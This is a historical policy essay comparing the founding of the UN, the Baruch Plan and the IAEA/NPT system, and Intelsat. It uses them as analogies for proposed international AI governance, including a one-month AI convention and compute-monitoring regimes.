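The four powers compared their plans from 21 August to 7 October 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The Americans and British met the Soviet delegation first and the Chinese afterwards, because the Soviet Union was not at war with Japan. The American draft was the most complete, so it became the basis for the talks. The powers published the result and invited comments from other countries, but they had not agreed on how the Security Council would vote. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to keep its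 veto even in a dispute to which it was a party, which the Americans and British opposed.

Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin settled this at Yalta in February 1945 by accepting an American formula. A party to a dispute would have to abstain while the Council tried to resolve it peacefully, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions or force against itself. The three leaders also set the date of the San Francisco conference and limited invitations to states that had joined the war and signed the Declaration by 1 March. Eleven states, from Ecuador to Lebanon, signed between 7 February and the deadline, according to dates in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*. Germany was close to defeat, so joining the war required little of them.

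Historians disagree about who should get credit for the Charter's text. Van der Merwe and Hadshar call Pasvolsky its foremost author, while *A Citizens’ Movement for Founding the UN, 1938–1943* gives much of the credit for the underlying working paper to James Shotwell, a historian who sat on the subcommittee and ran a private study group on the post-war peace. American accounts treat the Charter as almost entirely American, but van der Merwe and Hadshar find good evidence that British officials understated their own contribution so that Congress would see the plan as American.

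### Winning over the Senate and the public

Roosevelt had campaigned for the League as a vice-presidential candidate in 1920 and lost, and he sought Republican support long before there was a treaty to ratify. In September 1943 the Republican Party endorsed American membership of a post-war organisation, and by early November both houses of Congress had passed resolutions supporting one. Roosevelt also put Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Republican senator, on the delegation to San Francisco. Vandenberg and John Foster Dulles, a Republican lawyer who advised the delegation, negotiated with the Senate in mind. According to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*, they expected senators to insist on preserving American influence in Latin America.

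The State Department meanwhile ran its first big publicity campaign. It sent the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people and gave groups around the country a film about the plan. Private organisations joined in, and the Woodrow Wilson Foundation nearly went bankrupt posting 318,000 free copies.

In polls collected by Van der Merwe and Hadshar, 43 per cent of Americans had heard of Dumbarton Oaks in December 1944, 52 per cent in February and 60 per cent in March. Support for the San Francisco conference was 60 per cent after Roosevelt's address to Congress in January and 80 per cent after Yalta, and by April 94 per cent knew about the conference. The campaign probably helped, but the polls cannot separate its effect from that of the news. Many people also seem to have supported the conference without knowing the plan, since 80 per cent were in favour when only about half had heard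 of Dumbarton Oaks.

### San Francisco

The conference opened on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt died and Harry Truman became president. Substantive work began on 7 May, when the four sponsoring powers' joint amendments were ready, so the drafting took 51 days. Each delegation had one vote, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. Much of the bargaining happened outside the formal sessions. The Office of the Historian's *Introductory note by the Editor* counts seventy-nine meetings of the American delegation and twenty-nine of the five big powers, by then including France. American intelligence was also reading other delegations' cables, so the Americans often knew which governments had doubts and about what.

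The smaller states won some concessions on subjects other than security. The General Assembly gained the right to discuss anything within the Charter's scope, and the Economic and Social Council became one of the main organs. Private American groups, which the State Department had chosen because they supported the plan, helped get a human rights commission and a mention of education into the Charter. The delegates included no withdrawal clause, but put on record that a member could withdraw in exceptional circumstances.

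Under Article 110 (United Nations, *Chapter XIX*), the Charter would enter into force once China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had ratified it, together with a majority of the other signatories. This minimum participation clause meant that any of the five could prevent the organisation from being created, which put great pressure on the smaller states. Truman used a similar argument at home, telling the Senate on 2 July that the choice was "between this Charter and no Charter at all" (Truman Library, 1945). The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July by 89 votes to 2, and it entered into force on 24 October 1945, when the five powers and twenty-four other states had ratified it.

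### Binding decisions and the veto

The Security Council's power to bind every UN member comes from Article 25, in *Chapter V* of the Charter. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order members to cut trade, transport and diplomatic ties with a state, and it can turn to military action if those measures are not enough. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. In 1945 the Council had eleven members (it now has fifteen), and non-procedural decisions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision.

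Some form of veto was almost certain. Congress would not have accepted a Council that could outvote the United States, and the Soviet Union would have demanded whatever the Americans had. The founders also expected the Council to command armed forces, and no great power would let other countries send its soldiers to war. At San Francisco the sponsors argued that their voting rule was looser than the League's, because a temporary member could no longer block a decision alone. They were right, but the League's Council had much less power to order anything.

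France's permanent seat was far less certain. Churchill pressed for it because he wanted another European power to balance American influence. The Dumbarton Oaks text gave France a seat only "in due course", and a committee at San Francisco deleted those words at Canada's suggestion. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, France also needed persuading to accept.

Delegates also disagreed about how far the veto should reach. In May 1945 the smaller states put twenty-three questions about it to the sponsors, who replied on 7 June. They said that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, but that the veto had to cover a decision to investigate one, because an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in the use of force. The veto would also apply, they said, to deciding whether a question was procedural and therefore exempt from it. Australia proposed an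 amendment to keep the veto for enforcement and remove it from peaceful settlement, but the amendment failed. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy.

The Soviet Union cast dozens of vetoes in the first ten years, many of them to keep out new members. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the United States also vetoed matters unrelated to war and peace within a couple of years, but it did not cast its first veto until 1970. Before then it could usually find enough friendly votes to defeat a proposal without using the veto.

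The Charter's enforcement system has worked poorly. Under the Charter, members were to supply forces through special agreements with the Security Council, but none has ever concluded one, and the committee of military chiefs that would have directed the forces was effectively defunct by 1948. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the Council could recommend military help only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. During the Cold War it imposed mandatory sanctions on only two targets, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. The Council cannot act against a permanent member that uses its veto. In February 2022, for example, Russia blocked a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Amendments to the Charter need ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of them can also block changes to the veto.

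The veto helped keep the great powers in the organisation, which the League had failed to do, but it also prevented enforcement against them. An AI agency that relied on the Security Council to punish violations would likewise be unable to punish the United States or China, the two countries with the most capable models. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have removed the veto for atomic energy, but it was not adopted.

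### A one-month convention for AI

The research organisation Forethought has sketched a one-month convention on AI, using the UN's founding as an analogy. The sketch comes from *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a January 2026 note by the philosopher Will MacAskill. MacAskill describes the UN as "a near miss for a meaningful global governance regime". In this account, membership was partly a reward for joining the Allies, and the United States wrote almost all of the Charter.

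MacAskill's convention would begin when a panel of leading experts declared that AI had crossed a threshold marking the start of the intelligence explosion. Technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators would guide the panel but not bind it. The threshold should come late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI systems to help them deliberate. But it should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before any one country is so far ahead that other countries' threats no longer matter.

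The United States would have promised its pause in advance. Other countries that wanted to send delegates would have to pause too and not steal model weights (the files that make up a trained model). The delegates would draft several treaties on subjects with little or no regulation, including limits on further AI development, new weapons, claims to resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings.

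Offering a seat in return for joining worked in 1945, when countries rushed to sign before the March deadline. But declaring war on a nearly beaten Germany took little sacrifice. A pause would take just as little from most countries today because they have no frontier models, but it would take a lot from China, whose pause matters most.

MacAskill answers several objections:

- **The League and the UN were both weak.** MacAskill replies that Western countries are now closely allied and stronger than their rivals, that distrust of China is lower than distrust of the Soviet Union was after 1945, and that narrower treaties, such as the one banning chemical weapons, have done better.
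- **The leading country has no reason to stop.** A pause would make rivals less likely to steal model weights, cut off supplies or attack. MacAskill also expects leaders to fear that an intelligence explosion could undermine their own power.
- **The treaties would be toothless because the United States would soon have all the power anyway.** It might choose to keep them, and the treaties could require an international project to carry out all further development.
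- **The plan suits only some speeds of progress.** MacAskill concedes that it would fail if the explosion took days or weeks, but expects it to take months or a few years.
- **A month could be too long if the leader's margin is small, and rivals could use it to catch up.** MacAskill expects a margin of more than a month, and thinks most countries would gain more from the talks than from theft.

The reply about incentives matters most, and it depends on timing. Rivals can persuade Washington to pause only while their threats are credible, so the panel would have to act early, when the evidence is weakest and a false alarm is most likely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Forethought also posted the note, raises the opposite danger, that governments might wait for an explosion that never comes while slower harms build up. MacAskill thinks the best alternative is to write substantive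 rules now, but he expects leaders to know more and have better AI advice later.

The time that the founders of the UN needed makes one month look very short:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First American draft | 1942 to March 1943 | 45 meetings over nine months |
| Redrafting in Washington | March to December 1943 | Nine months |
| Dumbarton Oaks | 21 August to 7 October 1944 | 48 days |
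| Yalta | 4 to 11 February 1945 | 8 days |
| San Francisco | 25 April to 26 June 1945 | 63 days |
| Ratification | 26 June to 24 October 1945 | 120 days |

The Dumbarton Oaks talks involved only four governments, which had an advanced draft, but they ran longer than MacAskill's whole convention would and left the voting rule unsettled. The San Francisco conference took twice as long to finish one treaty as the AI delegates would have to write several. The AI delegates might also get little notice, because the panel could declare the threshold crossed at any time, whereas the invitations to San Francisco went out seven weeks ahead.

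MacAskill has partial answers. The month could be extended, and MacAskill expects a planned convention to prompt more drafting beforehand. AI systems could also do much of the legal drafting in hours. But faster drafting would not have settled the Security Council's voting rule any sooner, since the rule fits in a few sentences and had to wait until Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met. A month might be enough for a closing session if governments had already agreed on most of the text and left only a few questions for their leaders.

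Even then, signing the treaties would not bind anyone. The UN Charter took 120 days to enter into force after it was signed, even though Roosevelt had courted the Senate for two years. If the American pause ended after a month, AI companies could resume work before any of the treaties applied. Governments could apply the treaties provisionally or extend the pause until they had ratified them. If ratification took as long as the Charter's did, the pause would last about five months, less than the seven or so months by which Finke estimates the US leads China.

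Forethought describes both of its notes as rough. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's is based on twenty hours of research that no specialist has reviewed, and MacAskill's is a work in progress from a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to continue. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also says it is unclear whether the convention's enforcement and technical details would work in practice.

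## International control of nuclear technology, 1946–97

Governments have tried twice to put nuclear technology under international control. In 1946 the United States offered to hand the most dangerous parts of the industry to a world authority, but the talks failed. Between 1953 and 1997, governments gradually built today's system, which is centred on the IAEA and requires much less of states. People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have this later system in mind, though some of their proposals are closer to the 1946 plan.

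### The world authority of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. The US State Department asked five consultants what the United States should propose to the commission. They included David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Less than eight weeks later, the consultants set out their answer in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that supervised the work.

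The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. If countries merely promised to mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of every lawful plant. The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who did any of this would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. Countries could still do most other research and run safer reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country gained a dangerous advantage from the ones on its soil.

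The consultants did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee wrote that the plan required the country to stop at some stage, and left the date to the government.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but added a system of punishment. The treaty would list crimes, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalty. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the penalties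 were in force.

Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the clause on punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to put off the Soviet Union. His objection was reasonable, because punishing a great power would probably have meant war with or without a veto.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then work out supervision. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, each state would punish its own violators under national law, and the veto would remain. The Soviet order would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Baruch's order would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners and ended the Soviet bomb project while the United States still had bombs.

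### How the plan ended

The records show that the Soviet Union both abstained on the Baruch Plan and vetoed it, eighteen months apart and in different bodies. Some accounts say that it vetoed the plan, while others, such as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, say that it abstained and the plan lapsed.

| Date | Body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Accept the American plan in principle | 10–0, Poland abstaining |
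| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Adopt a first report containing the plan | 10–0, Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
| September 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission | Adopt a second, more detailed report | 10–1, Poland abstaining |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the plan | 9–2, a Soviet veto |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the reports to the General Assembly | 9–0, Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining |
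| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the plan | 40–6, four abstaining |

*Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (The Harvard Crimson, 1946) reports that Gromyko withdrew from the discussion before the vote of 20 December. He returned on 30 December but abstained, which could not block anything because the commission had no veto and could only make recommendations.

By May 1948 the commission had reported a deadlock and asked to suspend its work. American officials then sought a Security Council vote that they expected to lose. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), a telegram of instructions, calls a Soviet yes "unlikely" and says the aim was to show the world that the majority's plan was sound and that Moscow had refused it. The department wanted the debate to end before Ukraine and then the Soviet Union chaired the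 Council, starting in July. After the Soviet veto, Canada proposed sending the reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko insisted that the veto applied to that motion too, but he let it through, according to the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948).

The veto blocked only a resolution endorsing a plan that had already failed. This weakens Guerreschi's argument that the veto defeated the plan and that an AI convention should therefore have no veto. Even if the Council had passed the resolution, creating the Authority would have required a treaty, and no voting rule could have made the Soviet Union ratify it.

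It is less certain whether a better offer would have succeeded. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), written for the New York Herald Tribune on the day of the December vote, reported that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority. But he had rejected the whole American plan in July, and the Soviet amendments of 1947 went well beyond the veto. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet physicists had started up their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote.

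American officials also disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1945 two of the government's scientific advisers thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, guessed twenty. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to make concessions in 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

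### An agency for peaceful uses

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed instead that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan did not cover weapons. The Soviet Union at first repeated its demand for a ban on the bomb, then joined the talks. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that eighty-two states attended the final conference in New York, which lasted just over a month, and that all of them supported the agency's statute. Seventy signed it on 26 October 1956.

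The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) entered into force on 29 July 1957. It needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. This minimum participation clause was looser than the UN Charter's, because no single country could block entry into force.

A Board of Governors, which now has thirty-five members, makes the main decisions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the rest are filled by election, with a share for each region. Every member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto. But the Board's powers were modest. The agency could apply safeguards, meaning checks that nobody is using nuclear material for weapons, to anything it supplied. It could check other activities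 only if the states involved asked it to. It also supplied little, because the countries with uranium and reactors preferred to sell them directly.

Eisenhower proposed far less than Baruch had, which is probably why agreement was possible. He offered fuel and technology, and asked the nuclear powers to give up only some nuclear material.

### The bargain of 1968

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) got regular inspection work from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Ireland had pressed for such a treaty since the late 1950s, and by the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one, because neither gained from more countries having the bomb. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, with the article on inspections still blank. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the two superpowers,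 Britain and forty other states had ratified it.

The NPT divides its members into two classes. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others to make them. All other members promise never to acquire weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

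The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uneven bargain, because non-weapon states took on a precise duty that inspectors check, while the weapon states' promise to disarm has no deadline and no inspectors. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. The members still agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, which suggests that most of them valued their neighbours' restraint more than they resented the five weapon states.

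### How safeguards work

Suppose that a non-weapon state runs a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Its government first signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares all its nuclear material and hands over the plant's design. From then on the operator records all the plutonium that enters and leaves. At least once a year it measures what is in the plant, and the inspectors check the result with this sum:

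Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the plant began with 100 kilograms, received 400 and shipped 450, it should have 50 left. A measured stock of 49 leaves one kilogram unaccounted for. Because no instrument is perfect, inspectors have to judge whether the gap is bigger than measurement error would explain before they suspect theft.

Inspectors compare any gap between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a large plant, measurement error can exceed this amount. If 8,000 kilograms of plutonium pass through in a year and the measurements are off by one per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal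 containers, install cameras and visit often. For separated plutonium, they aim to detect a diversion within about a month.

IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the director general through the deputy in charge of safeguards (*Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*). The director general informs the Board, which can call on the state to correct the breach and can cut off assistance. The Board must also report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly (VCDNP 2022). VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases up to 2022. In the Security Council, the five permanent members can use the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

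### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They counted the research fuel and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites.

The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere, and within months they had found a large enrichment effort and learned that Iraq had begun a crash plan to make a bomb from the fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding. The earlier accounts had been accurate, but accounting can show only whether declared material is missing, not whether a country has declared everything.

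The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often on twenty-four hours' notice, and take dust and soil samples that may reveal secret work.

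The Additional Protocol binds only states that choose to join it. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 135 of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified it by May 2023, and four had not concluded even the basic safeguards agreement that the treaty requires. The governments that most need watching can stay out, and the unlimited access that exposed Iraq's programme came from a Security Council order against a defeated country.

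### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

The NPT allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice but suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months ended, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and new power plants. That deal collapsed in 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

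A government could therefore prepare for a weapon as a member, threaten to leave when inspectors came close to discovering the work, and keep everything it had built. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in 2003 but took no action, and first imposed nuclear sanctions after the test. The four months' notice that Finke suggests for an AI treaty would raise the same problem, because a cheating member could leave before the others had agreed on what to do.

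### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Later proposals are more detailed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an International AI Agency like the IAEA and a treaty like the NPT for advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries, export controls and hardware limits and could halt very large training runs.

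All these plans try to do with AI chips what the IAEA does with uranium and plutonium. The analogy fits some parts of the system much better than others:

| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stocks of uranium and plutonium | A register of advanced chips | Well, because chips are separate objects that inspectors can count |
| Controls on enrichment equipment | Controls on chipmaking machines | Well, while few companies can make them |
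| Samples that reveal secret nuclear work | Power use and heat that reveal large data centres | Partly, because they don't show what the computers are doing |
| Measurements showing how far a country has enriched its uranium | Meters recording how much computing a chip has done | Not yet, because nobody has a working secure meter |
| Guarded stores of plutonium | Guarded model weights | Poorly, because a thief can take a copy |
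| A fixed "significant quantity" | A limit on training compute | Poorly, because better algorithms need less computing |

Chips should be easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items, while measurements at a plutonium plant always have some error. The Taiwanese company TSMC also makes most advanced chips, so there are few suppliers to track. But chips give off no radiation, so border guards can't detect them as they can plutonium.

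The chip's use is harder to check. An inspector can measure a uranium sample and tell whether it has been enriched to weapons grade, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. Proposals therefore rely on meters or secure processors inside the chip. Ansari reports an estimate that these would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely. Even if the meters were not tamper-proof, they would help a great deal if tampering left evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

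A hidden AI programme like Iraq's nuclear one is also possible. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could in theory have disguised its training as fifty-eight smaller runs. Newer methods let distant computers train a model together while exchanging data only occasionally, so a secret project might not need one large building.

Material accounting can't detect the theft of model weights. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a store, the store is a kilogram short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the books still balance. Frontier models run to terabytes, which may make a theft easier to notice, but nobody can recall a copy. Inspectors would have to catch a forbidden model before or during training, because finding it afterwards might be too late.

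The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has kept the same significant quantity for decades. But algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computing needed for a given AI ability. A developer can also train a large model in secret and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under a computing limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed limit would soon be out of date, and suggest that experts lower it as smaller models pass the same tests. The agency would have to monitor more data centres after each reduction.

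The biggest difference between nuclear and AI control is that the NPT does not require the leading nuclear powers to accept inspection, while an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China. In this respect an "IAEA for AI" is closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which the leading powers never agreed on, than to the IAEA. The plan's idea of banning an activity for everyone except an international authority could still be useful. If only licensed sites could run the largest training jobs, any such job at an unlicensed site would be a violation whatever its purpose. But there was almost no civilian nuclear industry to disrupt in 1946, whereas companies already use large data centres for many ordinary services.

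### Did the treaty stop the spread?

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the nuclear control system mostly did not work. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the NPT began, and four more have acquired them since. On this view, American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because most allies gave up the idea of a bomb when they believed the United States would defend them. Israel built its weapons when American support was uncertain, and many South Koreans now want their own for a similar reason.

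American protection clearly helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could both have built bombs, and it is hard to imagine either going without them if it had faced the Soviet Union alone. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also seems to have worked better than the four nuclear-armed countries outside its five recognized nuclear states suggest. Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do.

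Several countries without an American security guarantee also gave up nuclear weapons or work towards them. Sweden studied building a bomb and then joined the NPT, and South Africa dismantled six finished weapons before joining in 1991. The treaty may not have caused their restraint, because governments that don't want weapons are the most likely to sign. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tries to adjust for this and still finds that members were less likely to seek weapons.

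American security guarantees and the NPT also worked together. In the 1970s the United States used its alliances to make South Korea and Taiwan abandon weapons work, and the NPT provided a common standard to hold them to and inspectors to check that they complied. American protection probably explains much of the restraint among allies, while the treaty helped make that restraint visible and extend it to countries outside the alliances.

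For AI, the critics' argument applies mainly to American allies. A country that could rely on American models might not build its own, much as West Germany relied on American missiles. But the United States can't offer China that kind of reassurance. Ansari suggests building AI controls in layers, with bilateral deals before a global treaty, and says that nuclear governance developed that way. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on a hotline in 1963, but they didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, four years after the NPT opened for signature. By then each could count the other's launchers by satellite, but satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing.

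## Intelsat: an interim agreement first, a permanent one later

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Its members owned the satellites jointly and voted roughly in proportion to their shares. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement, and a permanent one took effect in 1973. Will MacAskill, who proposed the one-month AI convention, uses Intelsat as the model for a different plan, in which governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

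### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States led. The telephone company AT&T already planned its own system, but most international calls crossed the Atlantic, so it had little reason to serve poor countries. Kennedy's government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, the United States decided to share the system before consulting any partners. It would have needed some foreign consent anyway, because other countries had to build ground stations or allow others to build them.

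In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company for which the president chose three of the fifteen directors. Comsat wanted to negotiate with one country at a time, but the Europeans refused and bargained as a bloc. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported in March 1964 that Comsat's insistence on separate talks had irritated them. They also disliked a plan to reserve half of the satellite system for the American military, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join on those terms.

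The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. The Americans kept the talks out of the UN, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. They also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) noted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years. It predicted, more or less correctly, that the Europeans would let Comsat manage the interim system only in return for assurances about the permanent one.

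### In force on the first day

The interim agreement opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. It entered into force the same day because it needed only two governments to sign without waiting for approval at home. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts fifteen countries that signed that day, eleven of them with immediate legal effect. These included the United States, so the Senate had no chance to block the agreement as it had blocked US membership in the League of Nations. The other four could apply the agreement provisionally while they sought approval. A founder that had neither approved the agreement nor applied it provisionally within nine months lost its place.

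Each government, or a telephone company or ministry it named, also signed a second agreement about money and operations. Comsat signed for the United States. A private company could therefore hold shares, vote and owe payments directly, without waiting for its government to turn the treaty into national law.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, less than eight months after the signing, partly because Comsat had ordered it before there was an agreement. By 1969 the system covered the world, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

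The founders had not settled whether Intelsat should have its own staff or an assembly of all its members. They agreed instead that a committee would report on the permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, that the United States would then call a conference, and that the new terms should apply by 1 January 1970. They also agreed in advance that the permanent organisation would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every member a chance to help set policy.

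### Sixty-one votes

Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American figure. The annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the starting shares as 61 per cent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, 3.75 for Canada, 2.75 for Australia and 2 for Japan. Each member's percentage also set its share of the estimated $200 million cost, which came to $122 million for the United States and $16.8 million for Britain.

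Comsat, the American member, could win an ordinary vote alone if enough other members attended. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets, large contracts and Comsat's own pay, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so Comsat also needed at least 4 from Europe, which Britain alone could supply. The other members together had only 39 votes, so they could not pass anything without Comsat.

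The European countries had 30.5 votes, enough to block a major decision if they voted together. But if the committee had not agreed within sixty days on certain urgent matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

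New members reduced everyone's share proportionally, but together they could never take more than 17 per cent. Even if they had taken all of it, the United States would have kept 61 per cent of the remaining 83 per cent, or about 50.6 per cent of the total, and the veto that came with it. Developing countries that joined later therefore had very little say, however many there were.

### The permanent agreements

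The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, shows that the United States wanted to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and to give an assembly of members only a minor role. Comsat's position was awkward because it was both manager and largest shareholder, and because its partners were paying a competitor of their own telephone companies and industries to run a system they partly owned.

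A compromise proposed by Japan and Australia in 1970 broke the deadlock, and in May 1971 the conference agreed on the text of INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971). Nixon announced in his *Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications* in December 1972 that enough members had accepted it.

| | Interim (1964) | Permanent (1973) |
|---|---|---|
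| American votes | 61 per cent at first | Follow use, up to 40 per cent |
| Major decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 in some cases after sixty days | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Body with one vote per state | None | Assembly of Parties |
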